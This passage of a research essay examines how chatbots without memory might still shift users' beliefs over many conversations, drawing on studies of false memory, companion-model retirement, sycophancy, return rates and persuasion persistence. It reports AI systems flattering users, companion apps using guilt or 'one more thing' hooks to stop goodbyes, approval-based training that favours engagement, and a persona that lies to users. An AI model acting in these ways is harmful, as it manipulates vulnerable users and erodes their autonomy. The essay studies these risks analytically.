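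Lopez gathered her cases by reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She didn't select them by a fixed rule from a defined population, so when she calls something common, there is no total to compare it with. People who post in public on behalf of an AI persona probably differ from those who keep one privately, and someone who tried a spore once and lost interest would leave little trace. She also found few transcripts, so her evidence about who suggested a transfer is largely what users chose to post.

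A commenter on the essay objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that people who sincerely believe a sentient being needs their help will naturally save its text and pass it on, which looks more like misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a persona can be parasitic even if the person helping it has good motives. The commenter's explanation is enough to account for continuity, because a sincere belief gives the person a reason to save the text and reuse it, whatever the model's own tendencies are. It also implies that the process should stop when the belief does, which fits Lopez's observation that users most often broke free after the AI told them a lie too blatant to accept.

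### How faithfully people remember

Human memory is less stable than a saved text. Since the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, researchers have described remembering as reconstruction, which attitudes and expectations can influence. Loftus and Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates varied with the verb used in the question, such as "hit" or "collided".

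*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could have a similar effect. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked. Some answered on a form and some through a chatbot with a fixed script. The rest talked to a language-model chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone accepted that there was a car, this chatbot praised the answer and added details about the car.

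| Group | False memories straight afterwards | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeable chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the agreeable chatbot did not fade over the week, and people remained more confident in them than the control group was in its own errors. The gap between the groups narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16 (as shares of the five misleading points), but only because the control group made more mistakes the second time.

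These were small details of a crime unconnected to the participants, but older research without chatbots shows that people can also form false memories of their own lives. In the original "Lost in the Mall" study, which Chan and colleagues summarise, 25% of participants came to report an invented childhood episode of getting lost, and a larger replication found 35%. When Scoboria and colleagues combined eight such studies, the overall rate was 30.4%. It rose to 46.1% when researchers included personal details in the suggestion, asked people to imagine the event and showed them no photograph. A long conversation about somebody's past could easily meet those conditions.

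People also lose track of where their ideas came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas and texts they had produced with AI and which without. They were most accurate when they had not used AI at all and least accurate when AI had helped with only the idea or only the writing. They remembered the source of an idea less well than the source of the finished text, and they were overconfident. Someone who returns to a chatbot with an idea from an earlier chat may therefore present it as her own.

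None of these experiments had people retell a conversation to a chatbot in a new thread, get its response and later retell the result. Their findings only suggest what might happen over such a series.

Distortion would weaken any influence that depends on exact details, such as a plan that requires the person to remember a particular claim or take several steps in order. But distortion can also strengthen a belief. Suppose that on Monday the chatbot suggests the man's sister *might* be jealous, and by Thursday he remembers only that she is. He may also forget that the idea came from the chatbot. If he then tells the chatbot that she is jealous and it agrees, he may take this as a second opinion on something he noticed himself.

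In the simplified model where each supporting message multiplies a person's odds by 1.5, the first message raises his confidence in a claim from 50% to 60%. If he recognises the second as a repetition of the first, he stays at 60%, but if he mistakes it for independent confirmation, he reaches 69%.

A bad memory protects people better against complicated schemes than against beliefs that grow by repetition. The model cannot choose which details the user forgets, so his memory is a poor store for an elaborate plan. A simple message, such as that his family does not understand him, could survive a good deal of distortion. Drift can happen even if no particular message survives, as long as his errors tend to favour what he already suspects.

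### When a company changes or withdraws a model

When a company changes how a model behaves, users keep their memories and records. Their reactions to the change give some idea of how much of the continuity they had been supplying.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay. Users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to research cited in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions of human–AI romance, includes a post from someone who complained that a tamer version had replaced their Replika and asked how to get the old one back. These users remembered the relationship, but the replies no longer matched what they remembered.

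The largest reaction followed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu concludes that a newer model may not effectively replace an older one for the people who use it, because the habits and expectations they built around the old one may not carry over.

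Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during the first days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Relatively few were about moving a companion to another service. Lai attributes this to users seeing the companion and the model as inseparable, as in the case of one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

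Other users did try to rebuild what they had lost. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts about the end or disruption of relationships with AI companions. Some people tried to transfer a companion's "essence" with summaries, chat logs and prompts. Those who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying. One user kept feeding archived conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing the companion would soon go wrong and "die again", and called this an addiction.

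Lee and colleagues interviewed several people who had moved their companions from ChatGPT to services such as Claude, Grok or Gemini, generally by copying over their memory logs and custom instructions. One found that her companion on Grok said all the same things, but a little less poetically, while another had to accept that his would be slightly different. Lai may have seen fewer such moves because the posts covered only nine days and came from a campaign to bring the old model back, which people who had settled in elsewhere had less reason to join.

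Copying the history was often not enough to make a companion feel like the same one. In *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese users during a change in regulation, some people said their companion was "still him" or had come back. Others described "a copy" or "a stranger", sometimes even when familiar features and saved material had survived. For example, the companion's presence changed if the new service could not send messages first. An earlier experiment, *Migratable AI* (2020), moved a conversational agent from one device to another. People rated it highest on trust, competence, likability and social presence when both its identity and its information moved with it.

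Users grieved when the model changed, and their attempts to recreate the old one failed. This suggests that part of the continuity was in the model's weights, as a way of responding that a written description captures only roughly. If users had supplied all of it, the change would have mattered much less to them. A person can take facts, beliefs and a character sketch to a different model, but the old model's tendency to push in a certain direction may not carry over.

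These studies record how a companion seemed to its user, but they do not measure whether the new model had less influence. Lopez's observations hint that it might have. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, she noticed that many people she followed began returning to their previous interests and writing more of their own posts. She had no comparison group, and OpenAI soon brought the model back, so the removal may not have been the cause.

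People can also learn from a disruption to keep better records. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people reported using more techniques to shape and restore their companions after damaging updates and after joining communities that shared advice. Someone who had relied on a single long thread may afterward keep a document that she can paste into any chatbot.

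## Why people come back without being contacted

A chatbot that cannot start a conversation gets another chance to influence someone only if that person opens a new chat. In a romance-baiting scam, workers keep up contact by writing to the victim every day. With an ordinary chatbot, the user keeps up contact and decides how often to talk. Beliefs fade between conversations, so they may not build up if the gaps are long.

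Some products, including some companion apps, now message users first. In 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT scheduled tasks that notify the user and a feature called Pulse that prepares a daily update. Meta tested chatbots that follow up with people who have recently talked to them. Users of such products no longer choose when every conversation happens, but the model may not choose either, because a timer can trigger the message.

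### How often people use chatbots

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from over 900 million in February, according to OpenAI figures reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and, as of autumn 2025, more than a billion for Meta AI. Monthly and weekly counts are not comparable, and neither measures how often the same person comes back, since a service could have a billion users every week while many people tried it and left.

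Surveys give more detail about personal use. Before the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults how they used AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of that third used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. The sample matched the census on basic characteristics, but people who sign up for a month of talking to AI may use it more than others.

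*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that many companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose a large share of their users over time.

### What people say they will do

Most experiments on whether people return to a chatbot ask them if they would use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments on sycophancy. In the first, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

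In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. On a seven-point scale, the effect was 0.83 points in the first experiment and 0.61 in the second. The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with 801 people, who also preferred the sycophantic replies.

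These figures probably overstate the appeal of sycophancy. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people avoiding a chatbot that condemned them.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged the user, without labels and in random order. When participants then picked one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

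### Attachment over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a trial with 1,364 people, some of whom had no chatbot. The rest had twelve conversations about personal matters, and the researchers reset the chat history after each one. Even so, people felt more understood over the three weeks, and this feeling started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

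This result fits target-carried continuity well, because a feeling built up in the user while the model started from nothing each time. But the effect on advice-seeking was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People also picked topics from a list of sixteen, so they didn't have to continue an earlier theme, and the researchers paid them to come back.

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They did this with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those with the warmer versions ended the month 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of interest in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation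 had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. The wish to come back may therefore need repeated contact to develop.

But people's greater enjoyment of the warmer versions faded. They found them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. The effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, and the warmest one put some people off.

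The trial also varied whether the model could use the user's earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but it had little or no effect on most outcomes. Warmer models seemed more personalised to participants whose model had no access to past chats. So a model may be able to give the impression of knowing someone without storing anything about them.

At the end of the trial, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

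### Whether people actually return

Few studies observe what people do when nobody pays them to come back. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial at OpenAI and MIT with 981 people. Participants were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day and received $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). We can therefore learn little from their daily return, but any time they spent beyond the minimum was their own choice.

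Most people did not add much. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged almost 28. People assigned to an expressive voice spent more time than those assigned to text (6.2 minutes against 4.4), though speaking may simply take longer. Heavier users finished the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because people having a bad month turned to the chatbot more.

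The best evidence that people do not feel a strong pull to return to a companion chatbot comes from Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group reported having used the chatbot again, while 62% of the other group reported having gone back to the word games. These figures are self-reported, and the participants had not been looking for a companion.

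A smaller study points the other way. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people had to talk with a chatbot for 40 minutes over a month, and they spent about five times as long. The study had no comparison group, so the extra time could reflect interest in the study as well as in the chatbot.

Usage logs show more directly who comes back. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses visits to Asta, a set of AI tools for finding and summarising research. First-time users who gave an answer a thumbs-up were likely to return, and those who took no action were the least likely. Clicking a link predicted return at least as well as a thumbs-up did. The result suggests that people who approve of an answer are more likely to come back, though a literature search is very different from a conversation about a family quarrel.

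### Keeping someone in a conversation

A chatbot can also get more of a user's time by making the current conversation longer, and some studies of engagement measure only this. For example, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports a link between romantic messages and long conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye, and collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used one.

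The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of the tactics. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of the same tactics and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
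|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer, but three also raised their intention to quit the app. A tactic that prolongs one conversation can therefore lead to fewer later ones. The promise of one more thing held people longest and did not make them more inclined to leave the app. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

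De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for much of the extra time. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a tactic, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. None of these experiments recorded whether anyone came back another day.

Field data also suggest that continuing a conversation and coming back later have different causes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied natural variation in how fast chatbots answered. On a French government site for comparing chatbots, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. But slower answers had no detectable effect on whether people came back within seven days.

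### How training can favour return

A model can become good at bringing people back without planning to do so, and without predicting later conversations or remembering earlier ones. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on separate groups of users and keeps the one that more people use again within a week. If it does this for many updates, the chatbot will accumulate traits that bring people back, much as breeders get friendlier dogs by choosing which ones to breed.

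The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success for ChatGPT.

Training on user approval encourages return less directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that in reinforcement learning, the company has a model write responses, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. One of these signals is whether users like the answers. The scores apply to responses, not later visits, so this training favours return only to the extent that people come back to chatbots whose answers they like. The logs from Asta and the intentions measured by Cheng and colleagues suggest that they do.

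An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how this can go wrong. OpenAI withdrew it after users complained that the model had become too agreeable. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The withdrawal also shows that a company can select against a trait that users reward, at least once the trait embarrasses the company.

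Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found some evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored somewhat below the moderate level that produced the most attachment in their trial. Selection for approval could explain the rise, but companies may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

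Return rates do not measure why people return. A chatbot that reliably fixes computer code will have a high return rate, and so will one that flatters people about their quarrels. Selecting for high return rates is therefore harmless in many cases, but it is most dangerous where users cannot easily tell whether an answer was good.

Small gains in the return rate have a large effect on long campaigns. The worked example with one message per conversation and no forgetting took twelve conversations to reach 99% confidence. If a user has an 80% chance of returning after each conversation, her chance of reaching the twelfth is about 9%. At a 90% return rate it is 31%, and at 95% it is 57%.

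### Who comes back

Some users are more likely to return than others, so the users who remain after many conversations can be very different from those who started. Suppose 10% of new users have a 95% chance of returning after each conversation, and the other 90% have a 60% chance. About 6% of all users will reach a twelfth conversation, and 95% of those will come from the first group.

An estimate based on the average user would miss most of the people who keep returning. The average chance of returning after the first conversation is 63.5%. If everyone had that chance every time, only 0.7% would reach the twelfth conversation, about a ninth of the true figure. Someone who studied only the people at the twelfth conversation could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that nearly everybody finds the chatbot hard to give up.

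A manipulator normally has to find susceptible targets, as scammers do when they collect personal details in the first weeks of contact. Chatbot users can sort themselves, because those who find the chatbot unhelpful or irritating leave, while those who respond well to it keep talking to it. The model does not have to distinguish between the two groups.

Long trials mostly remove this sorting, because researchers pay people to stay. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all twelve sessions, and drop-out did not differ significantly between conditions. Keeping people in a trial is good practice for measuring a chatbot's average effect on those who keep using it. But in ordinary life, many of those participants would have left after a session or two, and a few would have used the chatbot far more than the study required.

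The sorting would be most worrying if the people who return most also change their beliefs most. No study described here shows that they do. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people more convinced they were right and more willing to use the chatbot again, but these are average effects, and each may come from different people. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the effects were larger for people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and found no sign that they were. This counts against the idea that only an obviously vulnerable minority is at risk, but it doesn't show who would have come back without being paid.

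People also return for reasons unrelated to influence, such as work, habit or having no one else to ask. Frequent users are not always satisfied. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less.

### Whether coming back is voluntary

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, spent six months studying 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. They interviewed all 18, some of whom also kept diaries or joined focus groups. Most had started with practical tasks and moved gradually to personal matters. Many knew that the chatbot tended to agree with them and worried about becoming dependent, but kept using it because therapy was too expensive or they did not want to burden their friends.

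We can reasonably call these returns voluntary. Nobody contacted these people, they could describe the risks, and several acted on what they knew. Some wrote standing instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them. One participant began avoiding character chatbot platforms after learning about their manipulative goodbyes. The low rate of return in Guingrich and Graziano's study also suggests that most people can stop easily.

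Vecchione and colleagues instead describe continued use as a constrained choice, because people accept the risks when they lack other support and the product's design encourages them to stay. Participants complained that the chatbot ended every reply with another question, even after they had told it to stop. A man who had built a romantic companion noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back, and called it an addiction. On this view, recognising the problem does not free users from it.

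The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define "voluntary." Continuity is target-carried if the person opens the next chat without a prompt from the model, whatever her reasons. Her reasons do matter in deciding whether manipulation caused the return. Good advice is a good reason to come back. But if she returns because the chatbot plays on her loneliness, the chatbot is influencing her through a weakness, even though she chose the time and typed the first message.

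## How much of the effect lasts until the next conversation

In the worked example with one message per conversation, a person could reach 99% confidence only if she kept more than about 91% of her log-odds from one conversation to the next. To estimate the share people actually keep, researchers have to measure a belief at the end of a conversation and again later, and compare the results with those of a group that nobody tried to persuade. Most studies of AI persuasion take only the first measurement.

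### Follow-ups after a single conversation

The best-known early result suggests that people can keep nearly all of a change in belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation, lasting about eight minutes on average, with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of the theory. The rest discussed an unrelated topic.

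Belief fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, it fell 16.8 points more with the persuasive chatbot than in the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original beliefs.

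Those point estimates predate a correction. *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The drop is still about 20% and still persists for two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

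Changes in political opinion fade much more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In the persuasive conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a stance the researchers had chosen. A month after the first experiment, they asked people who had talked to GPT-4o for their opinions again. They found that 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

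*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, on British policy questions. When 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving about 14% of it. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the study could not distinguish from zero. AI had also persuaded people to give more money to a children's charity, but it had no detectable advantage over the canvassers when participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later.

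The conspiracy and political experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap in how long their effects lasted. Whether a plot took place is a question of fact, and someone who has seen the evidence against it may consider the matter settled. Opinions about taxes or immigration depend partly on values, and people keep hearing the other side. The conspiracy chatbot also addressed the specific evidence each participant had offered. No experiment has varied these features one at a time to see which makes a change last.

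### Whether the persuader needs to know the person

A model without memory may also be at a disadvantage because it does not know whom it is talking to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving some models information about the participant. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In others, the researchers trained models on conversations that included details such as age, education and political party, or used such details to choose the most promising of several possible replies.

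Overall, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the effect, and no method added more than one point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so a model with no information about the person lost less than a twentieth of its influence. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked better, and a model can do that without knowing anything about the person.

This supports the view that a persuader does not need a record, at least on political questions. But a profile is different from a history, and the researchers did not test whether it helps to know which arguments a person rejected last week or what she has already conceded. The models without a profile could also read whatever she wrote during the conversation. On a private subject such as a family quarrel, a chatbot would need many more facts, although the user normally supplies them.

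### Comparing the figures with the threshold

In the worked example, one conversation moves an undecided person by ten points, about as much as a whole conversation did in the political experiments. This makes 0.91 a reasonable threshold to compare those experiments with, if we also assume that a rating of agreement works like a probability, that each person keeps the same share of the change as the group average, and that the effect shrinks by the same fraction every day.

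If 36% to 42% of the effect remains after 30 days, about 97% lasts from one day to the next and about 80% from one week to the next. Someone who returned every day would then pass 99% confidence after 14 conversations, while someone who returned once a week would never get beyond about 88%. To reach 99%, a person could leave at most roughly three days between conversations. The conspiracy results imply enough retention to reach 99% even with two months between conversations.

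However, the effect probably doesn't shrink by the same proportion every day. At that rate, less than 0.02% of a political effect would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that about 14% remained after ten months for the typical participant. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that part of the effect disappears quickly and part lasts for a long time.

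If most of the fading happens in the first day or two, even someone who talks to the AI every day may retain too little of the effect to stay above the threshold. But if part of each conversation's effect is permanent, those parts add up without limit, as the last two rows of the table show. All rows assume that each conversation initially multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| What happens between conversations | Highest belief | Conversations to reach 99% |
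|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | No ceiling | 12 |
| The whole accumulated change shrinks to 97% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| The whole accumulated change shrinks to 80% | 88% | Never |
| The whole accumulated change shrinks to 40% | 66% | Never |
| 40% of each conversation's effect is permanent and the rest vanishes | No ceiling | 27 |
| 14% of each conversation's effect is permanent and the rest vanishes | No ceiling | 75 |

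In both rows with 40%, a follow-up study after one conversation and one gap would find that 40% of the effect had survived. Yet the person levels off at 66% in one row and passes 99% after 27 conversations in the other. Follow-ups after a single conversation therefore cannot show whether the effects of many conversations accumulate, however accurately they measure what is left.

A group that keeps 40% of an effect on average might consist of people who each keep 40%, or of two in five who keep all of it and three in five who keep none. Those who keep all of it would need only 12 conversations. However, the calculation assumes that the last conversation moves a person as much as the first. A chatbot that repeats itself would probably have less effect each time, and nobody has measured how quickly its influence would decline.

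### Studies with more than one conversation

Experiments that could answer these questions are rare. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found only seven eligible studies that compared language models with human persuaders. These yielded 12 results, seven from participants who read a single fixed message and five from participants who had a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that most research relies on one-off scenarios and call for studies that track whether effects persist, strengthen or decay. Their count is incomplete because their search ended in May 2025 and they left out studies with no human persuader, such as the conspiracy experiments.

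*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 770 Italian adults who each had four ten-turn conversations with a chatbot, one week apart, in spring 2025. Each person kept the same model and topic throughout. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 and Mistral Large.

After every conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the chatbot had seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic, then wrote at least 50 words about what they now thought.

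Participants gave their opinions only after each conversation, so these measures cannot show how much of a change lasts the week. Another rating just before the next conversation would be needed to separate what they lost during the gap from what the new conversation added. The question about opinion change also asks how much people changed but not in which direction. Carrillo and colleagues present the data without analysing how opinions developed over the four weeks.

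The paper also describes no control group that talked about something neutral, so researchers cannot separate the chatbot's influence from the effects of a month of news or of answering the same questions four times. It doesn't specify whether the model received the earlier conversations, and it describes no comparison between models with and without them. The models also had no side to argue. Their hidden instructions were to point out fallacies in the user's first message and never let the user change the subject, while cards on the screen encouraged users to challenge the models.

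Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. The data therefore cover only 29% of those who registered, all of them willing to argue with a chatbot every week for a month. They may be more patient than those who left, or more open to the chatbot's arguments.

*Tailored to you* (2026) compared three memory conditions among participants who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no record of earlier sessions, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a summary of the participant's answers to an initial survey. Adding a belief rating immediately before and after each session to a design like this would directly measure how much of a belief change lasts until the next session, and would show whether the model's own record affects that.

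### What people add between conversations

How much of a conversation's effect lasts until the next one depends both on what users forget and on how they think about the conversation afterwards. While thinking about it, they can change their own attitudes by coming up with new arguments. Psychologists call this self-persuasion.

Such changes tend to last. In *Relative Persistence of Opinion Change Induced by Active Compared to Passive Participation* (Watts, 1967), some students wrote an argument for a position and others read one. Both groups changed their opinions by a similar amount at first, but six weeks later the change had lasted better among the writers. *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (Tesser, 1978) reviews experiments in which people often came to feel more strongly about something they already liked or disliked after just thinking about it for a short time.

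Rehearsal also slows forgetting. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down what they remembered. A week later, those who had recalled the passage remembered 56% of it, and those who had reread it remembered 42%.

A chatbot user may do all of this without encouragement. Between Monday and Thursday, the man with the jealous sister can go over old quarrels and pick out the ones that fit his new idea. When he explains the problem in a new chat, he recalls the idea and argues for it in his own words. He may then start Thursday's conversation more convinced than he was at the end of Monday's, which would be a retention above 1 in the formula.

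Reflection can also work against the chatbot. Someone who thinks of good objections during the week will come back less convinced. The man may remember, for instance, a time when his sister was generous. Self-persuasion strengthens whichever thoughts a person has, so it favours beliefs they already find plausible or want to hold.

The closest experiment with a chatbot had a benign aim. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase people's intellectual humility, meaning their willingness to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. The chatbot explained the idea, asked questions about it and had participants invent situations in which it would help. A control group had an unrelated conversation of the same length. Among 400 people, the reflective conversation raised humility scores by 0.19 points on a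 seven-point scale, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

The margin of error on that result allows for a loss of about half the effect in two weeks, or a gain of similar size. Mahjabin and Baten also did not include a group that received the same ideas without having to produce examples, so the experiment doesn't show that self-persuasion made the change last.

People may keep a way of reasoning from a conversation as well as a conclusion. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a later test of the debunking chatbot with 1,514 adults who held conspiracy beliefs about two recent attacks on American political figures. The research suggests that one conversation may make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about events that had not yet happened when they talked to the chatbot.

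### Small commitments and larger requests

Actions, like beliefs, can connect two encounters. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, an effect now called the foot in the door.

In their first experiment, a caller telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through the cupboards and list her household products. Of the women who had received no earlier call, 22% agreed. Of those who had answered eight short questions from the same caller three days earlier about the soaps they used, 53% agreed. A friendly call without the questions had much less effect. The rate was 28% among women who had only heard about the caller's organisation and 33% among those who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked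 them.

In the second experiment, different people made the two requests, so the caller no longer linked them. The first went door to door and asked residents either to display a small sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, the second person, who claimed to represent a different organisation, asked them to put a very large, badly lettered sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn.

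| First visit | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

The second visitor had no relationship with the residents and made the same request to all of them, so only the residents could carry an effect from the first visit to the second. A petition about California's beauty made people more willing to advertise safe driving, so the effect did not depend on the two requests sharing a subject. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to the first request come to see themselves as people who take action for good causes.

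This is close to target-carried continuity, but the researchers still organised the sequence by deciding which request came first and sending the second visitor to the right addresses. With a chatbot, the user starts the second conversation herself, and no one may have planned a larger request for it. The experiment shows that a persuader can benefit from a commitment without remembering it.

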